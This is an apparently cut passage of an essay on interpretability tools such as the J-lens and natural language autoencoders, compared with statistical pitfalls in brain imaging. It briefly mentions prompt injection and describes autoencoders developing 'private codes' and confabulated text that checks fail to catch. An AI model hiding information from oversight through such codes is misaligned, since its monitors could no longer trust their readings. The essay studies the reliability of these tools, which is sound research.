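In its last step, a language model scores the possible next tokens by multiplying the final vector by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix W_U. An older tool called the logit lens applies this step to an activation from a middle layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works fairly well near the end of the network but often gives gibberish earlier on, because the model encodes information differently from layer to layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the J-lens, which adds a translation step.

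The translation comes from calculating the effects of tiny nudges. If one number in an activation rises slightly, the numbers in the final layer change slightly too, both at the same token and at later ones. A Jacobian is the table of all these rates of change. For example, if raising the third number by 0.01 raises the fifth number of the final vector by 0.02, the corresponding entry is 2. The rates vary with the prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged them over a thousand prompts and over pairs of positions within each prompt:

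J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J·h))

Each layer has its own J. The norm function rescales the vector as the model does before its last step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researcher then reads the most probable tokens.

The J-lens averages Jacobians across prompts. A single prompt's Jacobian mixes a general readiness to mention a concept with whatever the model is doing with the concept at that moment, and averaging keeps mainly the general part. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares the J-lens with the logit lens on a small Gemma model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26, while the J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layers 22 to 24, after which words such as "legs" and "claws" ranked higher.

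The J-lens can only name concepts that have a token of their own. Gurnee and colleagues note that "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, shows up as two separate words that the reader must put together. The lens also doesn't show how the words it lists are related. In roughly the first third of the network, the readings are mostly noise, and the researchers don't know whether those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to read them.

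A model can also use a concept that doesn't appear on the list. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When it was asked to predict that word, it chose an adjective, but "adjective" didn't appear anywhere in the readings. When it was asked instead for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" and related words appeared at three positions in the same passage.

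The full list of scores might contain nearly everything in the activation, since there are more tokens than dimensions, but nobody reads a score for every token. Gurnee and colleagues estimated that about 25 of the lens's directions are meaningfully active at once, and found that a combination of that many accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations. That small part may still matter a great deal, since interventions suggest that it strongly influences what the model can report.

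Outside researchers Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens favours what they call coherent features. These are roughly directions along which a small disturbance grows strongly and consistently as it passes through the network. If a concept's effects vary a lot with context, they would tend to cancel out in the lens's average. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, lists the lens's restriction to tokens and its limited range of layers as open problems.

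Anthropic gave an early draft to another group, which rebuilt the J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B with only 25 prompts. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases. On sentences of unclear genre, such as a line of verse that reads like prose, the lens often listed phrases meaning "what does this mean". A model without such tokens could be doing the same thing, but the lens would have no token to show it. The group considered the J-lens useful for suggesting hypotheses but less useful for confirming them, and wanted more data on how often it gives false positives.

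### Natural language autoencoders

An NLA writes prose, so it isn't limited to a fixed vocabulary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic built theirs from two modified copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives a prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where a word would normally go, and writes four or five short snippets of text. The reconstructor has the model's layers only up to the one the activation came from, and it predicts the original activation from the text alone.

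Training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that the reconstructor can convert back accurately. Meanwhile the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

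FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Suppose always guessing h̄ gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

L doesn't require the text to be readable or related to the activation's content. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE went up. The researchers addressed this with a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" there. Then they trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Claude saw only the passage, so its summaries were informed guesses. The warm start alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training, with a penalty for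 drifting too far from the initial writing style, raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The NLA therefore fails to reproduce some 20 to 40% of the variation. It also ignores the activation's overall size, because the researchers scale every activation to length 1, and it covers only one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. A high FVE doesn't guarantee that the NLA preserved the important parts. The J-lens results suggest that a few percent of the variation can matter far more than its size implies, and an NLA could lose those few percent and still score well.

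### How much of the text is true

NLA text often contains confabulations, which are invented details presented as fact. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a passage explaining that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the performer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description was correctly about someone's real name, but it gave that name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The last two surnames slightly resemble Grizzell.

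Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often this happens with the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. They had a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, extract claims about the input text from each description and check them against that text. Claims about the text's theme were true about 64% of the time, claims that named a person, place or other entity 28%, and claims about specific details 24%. Many of the false claims were still related to the text's subject.

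When the researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that appeared at several of those tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and giving little weight to a detail that appears only once.

On average, deleting a false claim from a description damaged the reconstruction less than deleting a true one, but the differences were too noisy to show which claims in a given description were false. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took 1,517 specific claims made by a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, and replaced each with a false alternative. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. That figure is a lower bound, since the method often failed to detect even a topic known to be in the activation.

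Changing all the details together can have a much larger effect. An independent researcher replaced every name, number and quotation in descriptions from an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B, which lowered the FVE by 0.22. Rewriting the topic and style while keeping the details lowered it by only 0.07. Yet about 90% of the details had no support in the input text. The false details together apparently gave the reconstructor a lot of information about the activation, even if changing any one of them would have little effect.

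Lek and colleagues also found both useful information and false details in the descriptions produced by four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One AI judge compared the claims in each description with the source text. Another judge saw only the description and had to pick the text's true continuation from ten options.

| Model under study | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the source | Correct continuation chosen |
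|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

The middle column probably overstates how much of the descriptions is wrong. A correct statement about the model's reasoning, or about what it predicts will come next, could count as unsupported because the source text doesn't contain it. But the descriptions also contain many invented names, which are wrong by any standard.

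It is less clear whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the confabulation rate stayed roughly flat in their Claude NLAs. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, an index combining unsupported claims with writing defects rose along with the FVE, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. A rising FVE therefore doesn't indicate that the text is becoming more accurate. The correlations are not evidence that better reconstruction causes confabulation, though, because two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither affects the other.

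### An NLA trained on false statements

An NLA begins by imitating Claude's guesses, so its text might reflect Claude more than the activation. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested this by changing the guesses, in a 2026 experiment that Lek and colleagues cite. They used Anthropic's code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, with 20,000 documents instead of the original 100,000. The control, an unmodified NLA, reached an FVE of 0.70.

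Zhang and Turner first added the same sentence to every one of Claude's summaries, "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer ended every description with it. The sentence disappeared within the first 100 steps of the main training, about 12% of the total. They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, so that it would be harder to remove. After 100 steps, 9% of the descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6% did. By the end, only two in 1,000 mentioned it, and neither expressed any affection for it.

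These results are somewhat reassuring, because training removed material unrelated to the activation. The descriptions have a length limit, so words about Carthage take up space that could go to words that help the reconstructor.

In the third experiment, Zhang and Turner told Claude to make every statement false but related to the passage. For an advertisement for a workshop on *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Despite the instruction, it nearly always quoted the passage's final word correctly. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 scored the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new passages. Zhang and Turner called the claims that passed "plausible" instead of "true", because nobody knows what the model was computing.

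| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false statements ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the normal NLA, although more than 99% of its claims were still implausible. The normal NLA improved its reconstruction while its share of plausible claims fell by nearly two-thirds. The final FVEs alone would not reveal that the normal NLA still made plausible claims roughly ten times as often as the other.

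Zhang and Turner offer two explanations. First, a few true fragments may carry most of the information. Both NLAs usually identified the final word, and earlier work had found that the last paragraph of a description, which deals with that word, matters far more to reconstruction than the rest. An NLA that Zhang and Turner trained only on the last paragraphs of Claude's summaries reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims may vary with the passage in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood about cooking and another about law, the reconstructor can infer the subject from the falsehood. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

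This test used one small, rather old model and a fifth of the usual documents, and an AI judge did the scoring, so the percentages probably don't carry over to the best NLAs. Even the normal NLA made far fewer plausible claims than the one for Opus 4.6, which had a lower FVE of 0.61. That comparison mixes different models and judges, but it is another case in which a higher FVE went with less accurate text.

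### Why good reconstruction does not certify the text

Suppose a verbalizer wrote "cat" whenever it should have written "dog", and vice versa. A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn to reverse the swap, and the FVE would be the same. This holds for any consistent substitution of one description for another, so a false description can give the same loss as a true one if it is equally distinctive. Šekrst and Geld describe this as the difference between identifying an activation and explaining it.

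Dingeto saw something similar in small artificial settings where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed what the paper calls private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. Dingeto then swapped in a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer. In the parts of the descriptions that contained codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still affected the reconstruction, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

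Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their order and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or word order. It is weaker evidence against false content, because a false claim translated into French is still false and gives the reconstructor the same information.

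Lek and colleagues point out that the loss can also fail to reward true information. If an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, the description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities. But those two directions still average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess doesn't improve and the verbalizer gets no credit. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, has the reconstructor clean up a noisy copy of the activation using the description. If the noisy copy points between north and east, "east or west" is then enough to identify east. In their retrained Gemma NLA, this reduced the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted from 78% to 61%.

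Others reward accuracy directly. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) used an AI judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones during the final 50 steps of training. The text became substantially more accurate with little loss elsewhere, although the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected into the model. Applying the same reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and evasive. The independent researcher who worked on Qwen 3.6-27B instead rewarded names and numbers that appeared in the source text. The share of names and numbers that appeared there rose from 12% to 42%, while the FVE rose only from 0.41 to 0.42. Along with the false-start experiment, this shows that accuracy can rise or fall a great deal while the FVE stays nearly the same.

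These rewards are also limited, because the judge can check only claims about the input text. An auditor already has that text and wants to know how the model interpreted it. Training could make an NLA very reliable on claims about the text without making it much more reliable on the claims the judge can't check.

NLAs can still reveal information that a model has picked up but cannot readily report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English, and similar facts about other texts. It usually did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the texts themselves. Scores on all of the researchers' tests rose during the first 100 steps of training, but some then fell even as reconstruction kept improving. One of these tests measured whether the descriptions revealed the method behind a mathematical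 answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace information useful to an auditor with information more useful for reconstruction.

The FVE compares a reconstruction with the exact original activation, and brain imagers have no such original for a scan. But an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 isn't directly comparable to the 52% of the variation in BOLD that Logothetis and colleagues could predict from the local field potential, because the reconstructor learned to interpret whatever the verbalizer wrote, while the meaning of the electrode's voltages didn't depend on the scanner. Dingeto's substitute reconstructor is more like the electrode, because nobody had trained it to agree with the verbalizer it was checking.

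Even an independent reconstructor would test only whether the text identifies the activation. Researchers can check claims about the input against the input itself, which is how they discovered the confabulations. They can't check a claim that the model suspects a trick or is planning a lie in the same way, because they have the exact activation but no independent record of what it means.

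## Running the analysis where there is nothing to find

Researchers who can't check a reading against an independent record can still find out how easily their method produces a false one. They run the whole analysis on something they know lacks what they are looking for, and see whether they get a positive result anyway. Scientists call this a negative control, and the best-known one in brain imaging used a fish.

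### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, reported scanning a dead salmon. They showed it photographs of people in social situations, in 10-second blocks separated by 12 seconds of rest, and asked it what emotion each person must be feeling. Then they used standard software to compare each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest.

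Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels showed a significant difference at p < 0.001, meaning noise alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in 1,000. Several of these voxels formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. If the subject had been a living person, a researcher might well have reported a region that responds to other people's emotions. But when Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of voxels tested, no voxels remained significant, even at a threshold of 0.25 instead of the usual 0.05.

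A threshold of 0.001 lets through about one voxel in 1,000 by chance, so 8,064 voxels should give about eight false positives. The salmon scan had twice that many, which isn't very strange. Neighbouring voxels share much of their noise and the software blurs them together, so false positives tend to clump and their number varies a lot from scan to scan.

Suppose a researcher tests 20 independent voxels at a threshold of 0.05, and none of them has a real effect. Each voxel has a 95% chance of avoiding a false positive, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of at least one false positive, called the familywise error rate, is therefore about 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which lowers the familywise error rate to about 4.9%. For the salmon's 8,064 voxels, the corrected threshold would be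 about 0.000006.

Bonferroni is often too strict for brain scans because neighbouring voxels aren't independent, so it can miss real effects. One alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. Suppose the three smallest p-values among the 20 voxels are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.007, the fourth is 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. Bonferroni keeps only the first. The usual false-discovery method compares the smallest value with 0.0025, the next with 0.005, the next with 0.0075 and so on, and it keeps the first three. Bennett and colleagues corrected the salmon's results for each kind of error rate separately, and neither correction left any active voxels.

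All the major software packages already offered these corrections, but Bennett and colleagues noted in the full paper, published in 2010, that many researchers still weren't using them. In 2008, 74% of the relevant studies in the journal NeuroImage had corrected for multiple comparisons. At one conference poster session, only nine of 42 had.

### Choosing voxels and measuring them with the same data

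A researcher can correct for multiple comparisons and still greatly overstate an effect. *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) begins with correlations that looked too high. In one study of 13 people, for example, distress at social rejection correlated at 0.88 with activity in one brain region.

Noise in either measurement limits the expected correlation between a personality trait and brain activity. A measurement's reliability is roughly how well it agrees with itself when repeated, on a scale from 0 to 1. Vul and colleagues put it at about 0.8 for personality questionnaires and 0.7 for fMRI. Even if a trait and a brain region were perfectly related, the expected correlation would be only √(0.8 × 0.7), or just under 0.75, but many published correlations were higher.

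Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 papers how they had calculated their correlations, and 53 replied. In 28 of the papers, the researchers had correlated the trait with each voxel separately, kept the voxels with high correlations, and reported the correlation for those voxels using the same data. This selects voxels whose noise happens to correlate with the trait.

The team repeated the procedure on noise, with ten simulated people and 10,000 voxels, and kept the voxels that were positively correlated with an imaginary trait at p < 0.01. With so few people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to pass that threshold, so every selected voxel was strongly correlated with a trait that had nothing to do with it. The team also searched 3,315 New York stocks over ten trading days and found a set whose prices had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature on an Alaskan island.

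The remedy is to choose the voxels using one half of the data and measure the correlation in the other half. The survey shows that the correlations in the 28 papers were too high by an unknown amount, but it doesn't show that the true correlations were zero.

Interpretability researchers can easily make the same mistake. If they train a probe at each layer of a model, use test examples to pick the most accurate one, and report its accuracy on those same examples, that accuracy will tend to be too high.

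### Testing the standard software

Many fMRI studies look for clusters instead of single voxels. The software keeps every voxel that passes a fairly lenient threshold, then tests whether any group of neighbouring voxels among those remaining is larger than noise would produce. This test requires a model of how noise spreads across the brain.

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, tested that model on scans of healthy people at rest. They invented the timing of a task and analysed the scans as if the people had performed it, looking either for activity across one randomly chosen group or for a difference between two. Any significant result was presumably false. They ran 1,000 random analyses for each combination of settings in three popular packages (SPM, FSL and AFNI) and counted how many produced at least one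 significant result, which should have been 5%.

Tests of single voxels gave false positives in at most 5% of analyses. But with a cluster threshold of p = 0.01, up to 60% of analyses found a false cluster. A stricter threshold of 0.001 gave far fewer, though often still too many. A popular rule of thumb, requiring p < 0.001 and at least ten neighbouring voxels, gave false clusters in 50 to 90% of analyses with nearly every tool. The final paper, *Cluster failure* (2016), extended the work to three million analyses and reached the same conclusion.

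The main cause seems to have been the packages' assumption that the similarity between two voxels' noise falls off along a bell curve as the distance between them grows. In real scans it falls off more slowly, so noise forms larger clumps than the bell curve would produce.

A permutation test avoids this assumption. To compare two groups, the researcher randomly reassigns people to the groups, finds the largest cluster in the shuffled data, and repeats this many times. A cluster in the original data counts as significant only if it is larger than 95% of the largest clusters from the shuffled data. The test kept the false positive rate at about 5% when Eklund and colleagues compared two groups, though not always when they analysed only one.

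*Cluster failure* originally seemed to imply that all 40,000 published fMRI studies were in doubt, and the press focused on that number. Thomas Nichols, a co-author, expressed regret about it in NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) and estimated that about 3,500 papers had used the worst setting. Some of those would have found effects strong enough to survive a better analysis. But Nichols also estimated that 13,000 papers had made no correction for multiple comparisons, which seems more worrying to me.

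Guillaume Flandin and Karl Friston, who work on SPM, replied in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that cluster tests fail only with a lenient threshold and that this was already well known. But FSL used the lenient threshold by default, so the problem evidently wasn't known well enough.

### Seventy teams and one set of scans

Results also depend on choices that no single correction covers, such as how much to smooth the images or how to handle head movement. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making risky decisions. Each team used its normal methods to test the same nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, and no two teams analysed the data in the same way.

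For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant result. About 6% did for three others, and between 21% and 37% did for the remaining five. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50%. Researchers who bet on the outcomes, including those who had analysed the data themselves, expected far more significant results than the teams reported.

Nobody knew the right answers, so this was not a negative control. The 20% is a rate of disagreement, and the rate of error could be higher or lower. Much of the disagreement came from turning similar brain maps into yes-or-no answers. The teams' maps were more alike before each team applied its significance threshold, and combining them gave a reasonably clear consensus.

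Practice has changed slowly since the salmon study. *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, a Scientific American blog post about the study's comic award, credited the study with changing how researchers think about correction. Yet 41% of 241 studies published between 2007 and 2012 reported no formal correction, according to a survey cited in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*. By 2018, researchers could run permutation tests with all three main packages, and AFNI had added a more realistic model of noise, according to *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018).

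Some researchers now also deliberately analyze the same data in many ways. *HCP Multi-Pipeline* (Germani, Fromont and colleagues, 2025) provides the results of 24 typical analyses of scans from 1,080 people, so that others can study which analysis choices matter.

### Networks that have learned nothing

AI researchers can create a control like the dead salmon by replacing a network's weights with random numbers. This keeps the architecture but removes everything the network learned.

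Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, did this with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They gave the randomised network 300 passages from film reviews and averaged each passage's activations over its tokens. Then they looked for correlations between the main patterns of variation in each layer and whether the review was positive or negative. Several correlations were significant at p < 0.05. These were the equivalent of the salmon's active voxels, and they expected a standard correction to remove them.

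They also trained probes on the same activations, with a result that is harder to dismiss. The probes predicted the sentiment of unseen passages better than chance, although the network had learned nothing.

This is possible because a randomised network still treats the same word in much the same way each time. The vector for "wonderful" is meaningless, but it is the same in every review. The average of these vectors over a passage is a rough record of which words the passage contained. A probe can then learn from the labelled examples that the direction for "wonderful" tends to go with praise, so the link to sentiment comes from the probe's training rather than from the network.

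In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to test how much a probe could learn by itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3, and trained a probe to predict the labels from a trained network's activations. The network could not have learned these labels from language, so a probe could do well only by memorising them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on a real task, such as identifying parts of speech, minus its accuracy on the control task. Some popular probes had low selectivity, which suggests that they could have learned much of the real task themselves instead of relying on what the network had learned. Testing a probe on a random network is a different check, because it keeps the real labels and removes what the network learned.

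### The randomisation test

Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison with random networks into a statistical test:

1. Choose a number that measures success, such as a probe's accuracy on new examples, and calculate it for the trained network.
2. Make B copies of the network, each with different random weights.
3. Repeat the entire analysis on each copy, including training a new probe.
4. Count the copies that do at least as well as the trained network, and call this number k.
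5. Calculate p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

Suppose a probe is 81% accurate on the trained network and the best of 20 random networks reaches 76%. Then k = 0 and p = 1/21, or about 0.048. If one random network had reached 82%, p would be 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result would not be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

The 1 in the formula counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference, the trained network would be one of B + 1 similar networks, and its chance of coming first would be 1/(B + 1). The p-value therefore can't be lower than 1/(B + 1), which is just under 0.05 with 20 random networks and about 0.01 with 100.

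Twenty random networks are enough for a single test, but researchers usually probe every layer. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers, so a Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to about 0.004, which would take about 240 random networks to reach. Researchers can instead compare the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network. This again needs only 20 random networks, and it also corrects for picking the best layer, the kind of selection bias that Vul and colleagues found in brain imaging.

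Méloux and colleagues applied the test to sentiment, using 1,000 passages and 100 random networks. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT comfortably beat random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers and a larger sample might have made the difference significant. But someone who compared the probes only with guessing would have concluded far more about what BERT had learned than the evidence supports.

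When they probed for parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. In a third experiment, they used Pythia-160m, a small open language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They kept the model's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained network was clearly ahead of the randomised one, but much of the geographic information was already in the word vectors. That information was real knowledge learned from text, but a researcher could easily have attributed all of it to the later layers.

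### Features from random networks

SAEs face a similar problem. A large SAE has too many features for people to name, so researchers often have a language model write the explanations. To score an explanation, they show the model more texts with certain words marked and have it judge from the explanation whether those words activate the feature. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that the model ranks a random correctly marked example above a random incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

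In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. In the largest model, the automated interpretability scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed activations were often similar too. A high score therefore shows that a feature has a good description, but not that the network learned anything interesting.

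They also ran a stricter control, replacing each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared. Scores fell nearly to chance. The random networks had apparently scored well because each word still had a consistent vector, as in the randomised BERT.

The evidence is mixed. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores did distinguish trained one-layer networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found that the gap in scores between trained and random networks narrowed as model size increased.

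They did find a difference that didn't show up in the scores. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract ideas. But high entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract, because entropy was also high in the control with fresh noise, where the features meant nothing.

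### Is a random network really empty?

A positive result on a random network is not always an error. Unlike the salmon, which had no thoughts about the photographs, the random BERT did receive the film reviews and carry some of their content forward. Heap and colleagues raise this objection themselves and give a mathematical reason for it. If a word vector is a sum of a few directions from a long list, multiplying it by a random matrix changes the directions, but the result is still a sum of a few. An SAE that finds a feature for the word "the" in a random network may therefore be describing that network correctly.

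Méloux and colleagues largely accept this. They do not conclude that the BERT layers that failed the part-of-speech test lack grammatical information. They reply that a comparison with guessing mixes up what was already in the input with what the network computed, and that the improvement over a random network separates the two.

I think the reply works, as long as researchers are careful about what they claim. A probe may be able to predict sentiment from a layer of a random network, so claiming that a model has learned to recognise sentiment requires a better result than a random network would give. Claims about what a model believes or intends require this too, because a random network presumably has no beliefs or intentions.

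Méloux and colleagues also describe other controls. Each removes something different, so each rules out a different explanation for a good result.

| Control | What stays the same | What beating it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network's activations | The probe succeeded by luck or overfitting |
| All weights random | The architecture and the input | The architecture and the input were enough |
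| Random layers above trained word vectors | The input and the learned word vectors | The word vectors were enough |
| One block of layers reset | What the rest of the network learned | The result didn't depend on what that block learned |
| Rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | Any other set of axes would have done as well |
| Partly trained network | What the network had learned by that point | The result was already there at that point |

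A control is useful only if it could change the result. Rotating the activations is a good check on a claim that one neuron stands for a concept, because rotation mixes the neurons. It is useless for an ordinary linear probe, because the probe's weights can be rotated to match. For example, the activation (3, 1) and the weights (1, 2) give a score of 3 + 2 = 5. A quarter turn makes them (−1, 3) and (−2, 1), and the score is 2 + 3 = 5 again. Shuffling the labels catches overfitting, but the probes on random BERT would probably pass that check, because the link they found between words and sentiment was real.

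Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network a low bar. The probe may still be detecting something that only correlates with the concept, and another explanation may fit the activations equally well. For a claim that a model suspects it is being tested, a better control would be a capable model without that suspicion, but researchers would first have to know that it had none.

These controls take little compute for probes. Shuffling labels or rotating activations doesn't require retraining the network, and researchers can often reuse activations they have already recorded. A full randomisation test of SAEs or NLAs takes more, because it would mean training a new one on every random network. That may be too much compute for a large model, though even one or two random networks would be informative.

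Brain imagers have no control as good as this. They can shuffle labels, but they can't reset what a living person's brain has learned and leave the rest intact. A dead salmon has no heartbeat, breathing or blood flow, so it tests only how the statistics handle the remaining noise. A resting person has all three, but also has unknown brain activity, and critics of Eklund and colleagues questioned whether such scans can be treated as having nothing to find.

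The 2018 follow-up answered part of this criticism by giving each person a different random task timing, which made no real difference to the false positives. It also found that resting scans from Oulu in Finland gave too many false positives in single-group analyses, even with the permutation test. The researchers traced many of these to a large vein near the top of the brain, where the signal happened to vary in step with the imaginary tasks. They reduced the error rate to 5% only after training software to recognise and remove the artefacts in those particular scans.

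## Whether a reading tracks the concept it is named after

A brain region can respond reliably to a task, and a probe can outperform every random-network baseline, without tracking the concept researchers name it after. A name such as "reward" or "sentiment" implies that the measurement tracks that concept and not something that usually occurs with it. In both brain scans and language models, accuracy is poor evidence that the name is right.

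### Reverse inference

In most fMRI experiments, researchers design a task that should involve a particular mental process and see where brain activity rises. Reverse inference goes the other way, from an active region to the process. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, found an "epidemic" of it in the discussion sections of fMRI papers. One team had scanned rats while they suckled their pups and while they received cocaine. Suckling activated the striatum more, and because the striatum often responds to rewards, the team concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine".

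As a piece of logic this fails, since processes other than reward may activate the striatum too. It would be valid only if nothing else did. But an active region can still be some evidence for a process, and Bayes' rule gives the amount:

P(X | A) = P(A | X) × P(X) / [P(A | X) × P(X) + P(A | not X) × P(not X)]

X means the person engaged the process, and A means the region was active. P(X) is how likely the process seemed before the scan, and P(X | A) is how likely it should seem afterwards.

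Poldrack applied the rule to Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that neuroscientists associate with language. He took the numbers from BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He drew a cube 20 millimetres wide around a point in the region and counted the comparisons with reported activity inside it.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
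|---|---|---|
| Activity in the cube | 166 | 199 |
| No activity in the cube | 703 | 2,154 |

The cube was active in 166 of the 869 language comparisons (19.1%) and in 199 of the 2,353 others (8.5%). If someone put the probability of language at 50% beforehand, activity in the cube would raise it to 0.191/(0.191 + 0.085), or 69%. The ratio of the two rates, called the Bayes factor, is about 2.3. By a common convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, and one of 10 or more is strong evidence.

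Poldrack points out that researchers mostly use reverse inference when the task was not designed to involve the process, so the prior should usually be below 50%. With a prior of 20%, activity in the cube raises the probability of language only to 36%, which still leaves it the less likely explanation. Finding no activity is even less informative, because about 81% of the language comparisons reported none in the cube. It lowers a 50% prior only to 47%.

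The Bayes factor also depends on how large a region the researcher draws. A cube 4 millimetres wide around the same point gave 4.5, and one 40 millimetres wide gave 1.7. The part of the frontal lobe that people often equate with Broca's area takes up about 20 cubic centimetres, more than twice the volume of the 20-millimetre cube. Using a whole anatomical region therefore probably weakens the inference further.

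### When the inference is sound

A reverse inference is strong when the region is selective, meaning that the inferred process activates it much more often than other processes do. Few regions are selective across everything a brain can do, but selectivity within a single task may be enough. *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se* (Hutzler, 2014) argued for calculating the probabilities within that task. Suppose a region is active in 60% of reading experiments that require people to recognise spellings and in 5% of those that don't. Activity in a new reading experiment would then favour spelling recognition by a Bayes factor of 12, even if the region also responded to music or pain, because the experiment involves neither.

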